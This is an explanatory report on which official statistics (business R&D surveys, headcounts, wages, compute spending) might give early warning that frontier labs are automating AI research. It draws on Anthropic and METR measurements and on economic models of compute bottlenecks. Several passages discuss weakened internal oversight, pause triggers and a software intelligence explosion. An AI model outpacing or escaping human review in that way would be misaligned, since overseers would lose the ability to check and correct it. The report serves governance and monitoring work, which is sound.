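# Which official statistics could give early warning that AI research is being automated

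## What is automated AI research, and what would count as early warning of it?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems. AI research includes choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Official surveys classify it as "research and development". Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies want to automate it, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) collects statements from their chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one was a few years away.

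Outsiders cannot easily tell how far AI research has already been automated. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after an expert workshop in July 2025 that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from AI companies. Governments survey business research, count jobs, record imports and track electricity use regardless of what those companies publish. Whether these statistics could give early warning depends on which development one wants to be warned of and how fast it is moving.

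### The stages of AI research

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages. The first is choosing ideas, such as a guess that some technique will improve a model or a theory about why a model behaves oddly. An AI system that took over this stage would propose ideas, discard the weak ones and rank the rest. In an early experiment from 2025, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and in some cases beat human experts.

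The next step is designing the experiment, which in practice means writing and debugging code and producing or collecting data. Automation is well advanced here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

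Running an experiment can be as simple as executing the code, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and somebody has to watch for signs of failure and step in. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does this. In an anecdote from Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs started to fail after an ordinary software upgrade. An engineer gave Claude the problem with very little explanation, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days.

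The last step is analysis. AI systems already draw charts and find patterns across runs. With fuller automation, they would also decide what a result means and what to try next, which leads back to choosing ideas.

Progress along this chain is uneven. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise of making a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. That exercise fixes the goal in advance, and choosing the goal is harder. Anthropic also took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred the best model's step to the researcher's 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments, when the researcher had made a good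 move, the models won only about 20% of the time. So people still do most of the choosing, at least at the one lab that has published such a test.

### Three things a government might want to detect

Research automation, in the strict sense, means AI systems doing parts of AI research that people used to do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has proposed a scale for degrees of automation, from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and AI leadership to AI working entirely alone.

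Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI itself improves, regardless of who or what does the research. Research automation may cause acceleration, but other things can too. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and came well before Claude wrote any large share of Anthropic's code. A government that took the speedup as proof of automation would probably have raised a false alarm.

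Research could also involve almost no people, with AI systems choosing the directions as well as doing the work. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on the supply of compute (the computing capacity used to train, test and run models), and that the remaining staff would mostly check and oversee the work. Chan and colleagues also raise a political concern, that a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities with few outside checks.

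AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated, so it would be a mistake to wait for full automation before looking for acceleration. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and found that the company's argument overlooked this possibility (METR, 2026).

### Why automation need not bring acceleration

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on coding and five on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, and the overall speed-up is about 1.8. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes five weeks. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it has a simple formula:

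overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the automated tasks used to take, and s is how many times faster AI does them. If p is one half, the overall speedup can't exceed 2, however large s is. Kwa, a METR researcher, gives the same bound in a discussion of Anthropic's code figures, for the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in reality they can rearrange it around the new tools.

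Anthropic has already run into the limit. As its staff pushed more code around the organisation, human review became the new bottleneck. Compute can also be a bottleneck, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week takes just as long whether a person or an AI wrote the program.

Some automated work also adds to the total instead of replacing work people were doing. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. Such work raises a count of tasks done by AI, but it may not make the next model arrive any sooner.

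Estimates differ on how much faster staff must work before overall progress doubles. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or around fortyfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls that very hard to believe and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. The gap matters for reading statistics, because a lab whose staff really were four times as productive would be close to doubling its pace by the lower estimate but far from it by the higher one.

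Automation can come before a large speedup in research. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, yet the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Acceleration does seem to have followed. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated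 speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

### What official statistics are, and when they arrive

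Official statistics are figures that government agencies collect and publish under statistical law or from administrative records, such as tax filings and customs declarations. Each figure has a reference period, the span of time it describes, and a publication lag, the time from the end of that period to the release. Agencies later revise many of these figures as late answers come in or methods change.

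To measure the US unemployment rate, for example, interviewers ask households each month about a single week, called the reference period, which is usually the week that includes the 12th. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes the rate early in the following month, so the publication lag is about three weeks, which is very quick for an official statistic. Once a year the Bureau recalculates its correction for seasonal patterns and revises the monthly rates of recent years.

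Economists also sort statistics by whether they move before the change one wants to detect (leading indicators) or after it (lagging indicators). Unemployment usually lags the wider economy, because firms in trouble tend to cut hours and freeze hiring before they dismiss anyone. New claims for unemployment benefit tend to lead it. Whether a series leads or lags depends on the event in question, so the same series could lag the automation of coding but lead the arrival of research done with almost no people.

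Publication lag is a separate matter from whether an indicator leads, and a useful warning needs both to come out right. Roughly:

warning time = how far ahead of the event the series moves − publication lag

A series that moves nine months before an event and comes out two months after it moves gives seven months' warning. If the same series came out two years after it moved, the news would arrive fifteen months after the event. In practice, recognizing the change would usually take longer, because one odd reading rarely convinces anybody and the second reading from an annual survey takes another year. Joel Becker of METR raised the basic problem in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), in response to the point that employment figures showed little sign of AI. He said that economic statistics describe what happened some months ago, and that much of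 the progress he had in mind had happened only in the past few months.

### Who needs the warning, and how soon

Policymakers may have to decide what labs must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Chan and colleagues observe that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and that this may not get faster just because AI research does. Governments that rush may write rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Automation could also weaken oversight inside labs, because automated researchers can produce more code and experiments than people can review, and staff who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

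*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs commit not to cross common capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Anthropic has written that a credible pause in development would need an agreed trigger. People would have to be able to measure that trigger in time, which is difficult even with full access to a lab's records. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

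The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect this point to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's findings. Even on its most aggressive settings, the group's own model had put the chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

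The forecast relies heavily on one loose assessment of one lab, and the forecasters posted it quickly and say the modelling may contain errors. Experts at CSET's workshop, more than a year earlier, disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to speed up or level off. CSET added that better data might not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, but it still favoured preparing at once. For planning, the exact date matters less than the fact that a serious forecast now falls within the publication lag of some official series.

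The speed of automation so far can serve as a yardstick. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's own research and development AI performs, based on ratings by Claude models. Claude led less than 1% of that work in February and about 26% in August, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). By August more than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or above, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. The figures are the company's own, and they measure how much research is automated, not how much faster it is getting done.

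A two-year publication lag is four times as long as the rise from February to August. A statistic for August 2026 would come out in August 2028, after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have overtaken the best human researchers. A statistic released in December 2026 would describe December 2024, when people at Anthropic still wrote nearly all the code. An annual figure would also obscure the change, because it averages February and August together. If the ratings are too generous to Claude and the real rise was only half as fast, the same change would have taken a year, which is still half the lag. The monthly unemployment survey has seven reference weeks between February and August.

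## What traces should automation leave in spending, staffing and output?

Even a promptly published statistic gives no warning if automation does not change it, or changes it in a direction nobody expected. Economists predict the direction with a production function, a formula that relates an activity's inputs to its output. The main inputs to AI research are compute and labour. How automation changes a lab's spending on each depends largely on how well one can replace the other, and nobody has measured this reliably.

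### A production function for research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula:

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, the amount of useful research a lab does in a given period. K is the compute it uses for research, L is labour, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much compute matters relative to labour. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other; ρ is only shorthand. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab short of one can compensate with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute holds research back however many people the lab hires. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

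Research effort R then improves the lab's algorithms at the rate θ × A^φ × R^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms so far and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The exponent λ is at most 1 because some effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

To get from this to spending, let r be the price of a unit of compute and w the wage. A lab that wants its research done as cheaply as possible moves money between compute and staff until an extra dollar buys the same research effort either way:

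γK^(ρ − 1) / r = (1 − γ)L^(ρ − 1) / w

Solving for the ratio of the inputs gives

K/L = [γw / ((1 − γ)r)]^σ

Multiplying both sides by r/w gives q, the lab's spending on compute for every dollar of wages:

q = rK/wL = [γ/(1 − γ)]^σ × (w/r)^(σ − 1)

The capital share of research spending is then q/(1 + q), if one leaves out other costs such as data and offices.

### How the capital share responds to compute

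A hypothetical lab that spends equally on compute and staff has a capital share of 50%. If the price of compute halves and σ is 2, the lab will use four times as much compute per researcher, and its capital share will rise to 67%. If σ is one half, it will use only about 1.4 times as much, because extra compute adds little without people to direct it. Its compute spending will then fall relative to wages, and its capital share will drop to 41%. If σ is 1, the share will stay at 50%.

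Compute's share moves in the same direction if compute becomes more plentiful and the lab values each unit at what it adds to research. With staff numbers fixed, doubling the compute raises that share from 50% to 59% if σ is 2 and lowers it to 33% if σ is one half. But company accounts record what a lab paid for its compute, which may be less than the compute was worth to it. If a chip shortage had held the lab back and it could then buy twice as many chips at the old price, its compute bill would double whatever the value of σ.

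*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab uses 1% more of that input. At a capital share of 80%, 1% more compute would raise research effort by 0.8%, while 1% more labour would raise it by 0.2%.

Labour makes up an unusually small share of AI labs' research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data that put labour at around 70% of research and development spending in general. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

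### Why automation can leave the share unchanged

AI agents run on compute but do researchers' work, so Whitfill and Wu count total labour as human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that a lab's inference compute can run. Spending on agents appears in the accounts as compute, so a lab that replaces a person with an agent moves money from wages to compute. One might therefore expect automation to raise the capital share, which is why Chan and colleagues suggest tracking it.

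But the agents may be very cheap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many complementary tasks, meaning that doing more of one cannot easily make up for neglecting another. As AI improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, which pushes spending towards compute. Each unit of compute also gets more research done, which can push spending away from compute. When a necessary task becomes almost free, a lab still needs only a limited amount of it, so most of the money goes on whatever is still expensive.

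A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let AI do a fraction a of the tasks at a cost of c each, while people do the rest at a cost of h each, and let τ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Then

compute's share of spending = a × c^(1 − τ) / [a × c^(1 − τ) + (1 − a) × h^(1 − τ)]

To use invented numbers, suppose τ is one half and AI does half the tasks at the same cost as people. Compute then takes 50% of the spending. If the cost of using AI falls to a hundredth of the human cost, compute's share drops to 9%. If AI then takes over more tasks until it does 90% of them, the share rises only to 47%. Compute's share is therefore slightly lower than when AI did half the tasks, even though the lab is much more automated. The calculation ignores compute for experiments, which would keep a real lab's share from falling so far.

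### What the elasticity might be

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four labs had divided their spending. Taking logarithms of the formula for K/L gives a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

The slope, σ, is steeper the more labs increase their compute per person when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024. The estimated slope was 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. At that value, halving the price of compute would raise a 50% capital share to 75%.

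That result may be misleading, because the largest models keep growing and a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

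Both versions fit the historical fall in wages as a share of the labs' research spending. In the first version, labs were replacing people with compute as compute got cheaper. In the version with large experiments, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and labs had to pay it because they had no substitute. Either way, the capital share rose over a period in which Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research (they call 2024 a borderline case), so a government tracking that share would have seen an increase that owed little to automation.

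The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, which is the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption would distort the results only if the true ratio changed. In the version with large experiments, it implies that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that this version's estimate could be badly wrong. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

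They found the same contrast when they varied the method, but the first estimate fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Below 1, cheaper compute lowers the capital share instead of raising it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They would like labs to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

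### Would compute hold back automated research?

The same elasticity, σ, is central to a dispute about whether automated research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, this requires φ to be above 1, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They think a φ above 1 is implausible because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

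In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that compute would probably be a bottleneck. They know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so they use the one between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is about 0.7. At that value, they say, an explosion would peter out before software became ten times more efficient. They also point out that researchers have been automating their programming for decades, with software libraries and lately with language models, with only modest benefits to scientific progress.

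Tom Davidson, who had earlier written with Daniel Eth that such an explosion was plausible, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from the fact that a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on the speed of research. As labour grows without limit and compute stays fixed, the labour term in the formula shrinks to nothing, and the ceiling is

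maximum speed-up = S^(1/ρ)

where S is the capital share at the start. Davidson assumes in effect that S is one half. An elasticity of about 0.7 then gives a maximum of roughly 6 times today's pace, and the estimates he had heard of from other parts of the economy give between 2 and 100 times. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop the bad ones early and optimise everything else.

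Davidson also objects that the economic estimates describe adding more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. He adds that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. He also argues that if experiments close to the size of the largest models were essential, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly matter until the amount of research labour had grown many thousandfold.

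But Davidson's ceilings depend heavily on the starting capital share. If compute already takes 80% of a lab's research spending, the same formula gives a maximum of only 1.7 times today's pace instead of 6, and 3 times instead of 32. A tenfold speed-up at such a lab would require σ to be about 0.91. So the capital share matters even to someone who distrusts it as a sign of automation, because it helps show how much a lab could speed up from extra labour alone.

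In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes a different kind of bottleneck, which is that some software improvements yield their full benefit only at large scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Some apparent software progress may therefore come from bigger training runs, which automated researchers could not speed up without more chips. Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still sees about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson puts the chance of a similar event at 10–40%, so their estimates are closer than their arguments suggest.

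For now, the feedback from better AI to faster research looks too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for it to do so, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this effect has been growing.

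A government choosing which statistics to watch would have to take a view on this dispute. If Erdil and Barnett are right, research cannot accelerate very far without many more chips, and there would be records of labs buying them. If Davidson is right, a lab could speed up several times over with the chips it already has, and its purchases might look normal.

### Why headcount may rise before it falls

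Partial automation may not show up as job losses, because it can increase employment instead. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) explains why, using a model in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several essential tasks. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so one poor result spoils the whole. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can concentrate on the others.

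Suppose a researcher spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the project's value is the product of the four qualities. AI then takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as the researcher did. The researcher can now spend twenty hours on each of the other two, which doubles their quality and quadruples the project's value. The researcher is worth more to the lab than before, even though AI does half the tasks. That value collapses only when AI can do the remaining tasks as well as a researcher who spends all their time on them.

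If automation makes each researcher worth more, a lab with plenty of promising research to do has reason to hire. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that headcount could stay high, or even increase, as long as people are needed for tasks such as setting research direction. Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that automating the routine parts of a job can leave work that fewer people are qualified to do, so wages rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the expert parts, more people can do what remains, so wages may fall while employment rises.

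In the economy-wide model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), automation at first benefits mainly workers. The total wage bill then peaks and declines, even though output keeps growing. Korinek and Suh note that workers' prospects can change rapidly once automation passes certain thresholds. A government that waited for AI researchers to lose their jobs might therefore be waiting for one of the last effects of automation.

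Rising headcount is not proof of automation either, because frontier labs have been expanding anyway. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the labs' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

### A worked example

A hypothetical lab employs 100 researchers at $1 million each and spends $400 million on compute for experiments. Its total spending is $500 million, so the capital share is 80%.

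If every researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, the median that OpenAI reported for its own researchers in 2026, the total over 230 working days (another assumption) would be $55.2 million. Compute spending would rise to $455.2 million out of $555.2 million, making the capital share 82%. OpenAI's figure is at list prices, and running the models may cost a lab much less. At half the price, the share would be 81%.

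So a lab could go from using no AI to using it heavily, and its capital share would move by two percentage points at most. Many other changes could have the same effect, so the ratio alone is not enough to identify automation. The share would also be 82% if the lab spent the extra $55.2 million on a larger training run and its researchers used no AI, if compute prices rose by 14% and nothing else changed, or if the lab lost 12 researchers to a competitor.

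Hiring could also hide the change completely. If the lab in the example hired 16 more researchers and gave them the same AI tools, its capital share would return to 80%. This is quite likely if AI makes researchers more valuable.

Separating AI use from a larger training run requires knowing how much compute goes to internal inference. Chan and colleagues suggest also comparing that amount with the compute used to serve customers, since both would grow if a company were simply expanding. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend on inference for research, but they quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Without a starting level, the growth rate doesn't show whether the share is now large or still small.

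A lab's total compute spending is even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) shows Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Total spending is growing so fast that even a large increase in spending on AI researchers could go unnoticed.

### The last bottleneck

Suppose the same lab has automated everything except choosing what to work on. Five researchers still do that. They cost $5 million and compute costs $455.2 million, so the capital share is 98.9%. Choosing directions used to take 5% of the time a project needed, and AI now does the rest 100 times faster than people did. By Amdahl's law, research runs about 17 times faster than it did with people alone.

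Then AI learns to choose research directions too, also 100 times faster than people. Research now runs 100 times faster than with people alone, about six times its pace the day before. The capital share rises from 98.9% to 100%, and the headcount falls by five. These numbers are again invented, and they assume that the lab has enough compute to keep up, which Erdil and Barnett would dispute, but the problem does not depend on the exact figures. Chan and colleagues point out that removing a final bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures of automation, because most of those measures record how much work AI has taken over, and by then it has already taken over nearly all of it.

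The table shows which way automation should move each measure. A plus sign means up, a minus sign means down, and a zero means little change.

| Measure | While people still do some essential tasks | Once AI can do those tasks too | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' wages | + | − | Labs bidding against each other for scarce staff |
| Researcher headcount | 0 or + | − | Company growth, or a change in funding |
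| Internal inference | + | + | A larger staff using the same tools |
| Compute purchases | + | + if compute is the bottleneck, otherwise 0 or + | More customers to serve, or larger training runs |
| Output (better models and methods) | Small + | Large +, unless compute is the bottleneck | Larger training runs, or a new technique found by people |

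## What do surveys of business research spending show about AI?

Automation should change what labs spend on staff and compute, and governments already ask companies about their research spending. The main US source is the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every year with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation. The survey and its predecessors have covered business research since 1953. Companies must respond by law, and since the 2018 survey they have also had to report how much of their research is on AI.

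### How the BERD Survey works

The survey covers for-profit companies with at least ten employees in the United States. For 2023, NCSES sampled 46,000 companies to represent about 1.16 million. About 21,000 of the sampled companies had a record of doing research, and NCSES included the rest to find research it did not yet know about. The sample always includes the companies with the largest research budgets or payrolls, so a big lab cannot be left out by chance. It might miss a new lab, because NCSES built the 2023 sample from the 2022 business register, which would not list a lab founded in 2023.

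Overall, 71% of the companies gave a usable answer. Companies that do a lot of research were more likely to do so. Among companies with a record of research, those that answered accounted for about 94% of the group's expected research.

The questionnaire collects more than 500 items, and different departments fill in different parts. Accountants report research spending by type of cost, such as salaries, and list purchases of buildings and equipment separately. Research managers describe what the work was about. Human resources staff count the people who work on research or directly support it, including technicians and clerical staff but not security guards or cafeteria workers.

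NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* put the number of research employees in 2023 at 2.1 million, of whom about 1.4 million were scientists, engineers and their managers. Changes at a few frontier labs would hardly affect totals of this size. If one lab dismissed 2,000 researchers, the 1.4 million would fall by 0.14%. NCSES's AI tables cover spending and numbers of companies but not staff, so they don't count AI researchers separately. The staff counts describe the pay period that includes 12 March, so those for 2023 were already two and a half years old when the full tables came out in September 2025.

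### What counts as research

NCSES's definition of research closely follows the Frascati Manual, the OECD's international handbook for research statistics. Research is work that adds to knowledge or finds new uses for it, including the development of new products. The manual requires the work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A lot of programming doesn't meet these criteria, and NCSES tells companies to leave out routine debugging, new features for existing programs, and new software that uses only known methods.

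AI agents do much of this routine coding. The 800 error fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 would probably not count as research on their own, although a lab that treats all its engineering as one research project might include them. If AI took over only routine coding, a lab that followed the rules strictly might report almost no change in research spending.

The survey's definition of AI includes speech recognition, machine vision, biometrics, recommender systems and sales forecasting. It is broad enough that a retailer developing a better way to predict demand may be doing AI research. Chip design can count too. In 2022, makers of semiconductors and other electronic components did $5.1 billion of AI research, more than software publishers.

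A more serious problem for early warning is that the question covers research about AI, whether people or AI do the work. A lab that works only on AI would still answer 100% after it started using AI agents to do its research.

### The AI figures from 2020 to 2023

NCSES rotates some questions to save companies time. For example, it asks about patents only in even-numbered years. The AI question does not rotate, and NCSES has published AI results for both odd and even years.

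The 2020 edition of NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* gives $20.6 billion for AI research. The NCSES tables for 2021 and 2022 give $28.9 billion and $37.0 billion. According to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026), the St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) found that AI made up 9% of business research in 2023, compared with about 3% in 2019. Nine percent of the 2023 total is about $65 billion.

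| Year | All business research | AI research | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $537.6 billion | $20.6 billion | 3.8% |
| 2021 | $602.5 billion | $28.9 billion | 4.8% |
| 2022 | $691.5 billion | $37.0 billion | 5.4% |
| 2023 | $721.8 billion | about $65 billion | 9% |

Business spending on AI research grew by 40% in 2021, 28% in 2022, and between 66% and 85% in 2023, depending on how the 9% figure was rounded. A government watching this series would have noticed the jump in 2023, but research automation cannot be the reason, because Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code before 2025. A more likely explanation is the increase in AI investment after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some companies may also have started to describe existing projects as AI.

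The series will almost certainly keep rising, whether people or AI systems do the research. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion for one quarter of 2026, which is already large compared with the series' total of $65 billion for the whole country in a year, although part of that compute was used to serve customers.

Large companies do most of the AI research counted in the surveys. About 40 companies with at least 25,000 US employees did $17.6 billion of it in 2022, or 48%. NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector* found that companies with 250 or more employees did 89% of the AI research in 2021. OpenAI and Anthropic employed at most a few hundred people each in those years, so the totals mainly describe large technology companies and chip companies. The AI tables also cover only research done in the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Google's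 parent company would report the work done there as foreign research.

### The break in 2023

Totals for all business research from 2023 onward are not comparable with those for earlier years. In the 2023 survey, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of research. NCSES calls the resulting decrease "meaningful" but has not revised the figures for 2022 and earlier.

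Business research spending grew by 14.8% in 2022, according to Hughes in *Business R&D Performance in the United States Nears $700 Billion in 2022*, and by 4.4% in 2023. SSTI, an organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, reported in a *Useful Stats* headline that real growth had come to a halt. Part of that halt was due to a change in how companies filled in a form.

The break probably explains little of the jump in AI's share. If total research spending had grown by 14.8% again, it would have reached $794 billion, and $65 billion of AI research would have been 8.2% of that, still well above 5.4%. The break is more troubling as a precedent, because it shows that a few large respondents can change a national total by reinterpreting the survey instructions. Companies may well have to reinterpret them again when AI agents do much of their engineering and they must decide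 which of that work is research.

### How much of the AI figure is an estimate

NCSES marks its AI totals for 2020, 2021 and 2022 with a flag meaning that more than half of each figure comes from imputation and reweighting. Reweighting accounts for companies that did not answer at all by giving more weight to similar companies that did. Imputation fills in the questions that a responding company left blank. By comparison, about 70% of the 2023 total for all business research came from reported data or sources of equal quality. Many companies can say what they spent on research but do not keep separate accounts for AI, which may be why the AI figures are weaker.

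For large companies, analysts try to fill in missing survey answers from public documents such as annual reports. OpenAI and Anthropic filed no annual reports in the years the tables cover. When analysts can't find the information they need, a program can fill in the missing answers using the company's answers from the previous year or those of similar companies.

That method can hide a sudden change. Suppose a company did $1 billion of research last year and said that 10% of it was on AI. This year it does $1.5 billion, half of it on AI, but leaves the AI question blank. If the program applies last year's ratio, it will enter $150 million when the true amount is $750 million. Estimating from similar companies has the same weakness if the company is changing faster than the others.

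The detailed rows are even noisier. In the table, AI research by companies with 100 to 249 employees fell from $3.3 billion in 2020 to $1.1 billion in 2021. That $2.2 billion drop is about five times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023, so a swing of that size could hide the whole budget of a young frontier lab. A company may have grown into a higher size class, or the 2020 figure, which is flagged as heavily estimated, may have been too high, but the published tables don't show the cause.

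### How late the figures arrive

The full tables for 2023 came out in September 2025, about 21 months after the year ended. NCSES listed 29 October 2026 as the next release date, 22 months after the end of 2024. At that pace, the survey for 2026 would appear in the autumn of 2028. Research spending would have to change almost two years before an event for the survey to give any warning of it.

The first results for 2024 show $765 billion in business research spending, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*. SSTI reports this as a 6.9% increase, although NCSES's published total for 2023 implies about 6%. SSTI gives no figure for AI. The St. Louis Fed analysis was published on 16 November 2026, after the listed release date, but still covered data only through 2023.

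The 2023 survey also asked companies how much research they expected to do in 2024. NCSES used their answers in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, which estimates national research for 2024. But that estimate came out in February 2026, fourteen months after 2024 ended, and it gave no separate amount for AI.

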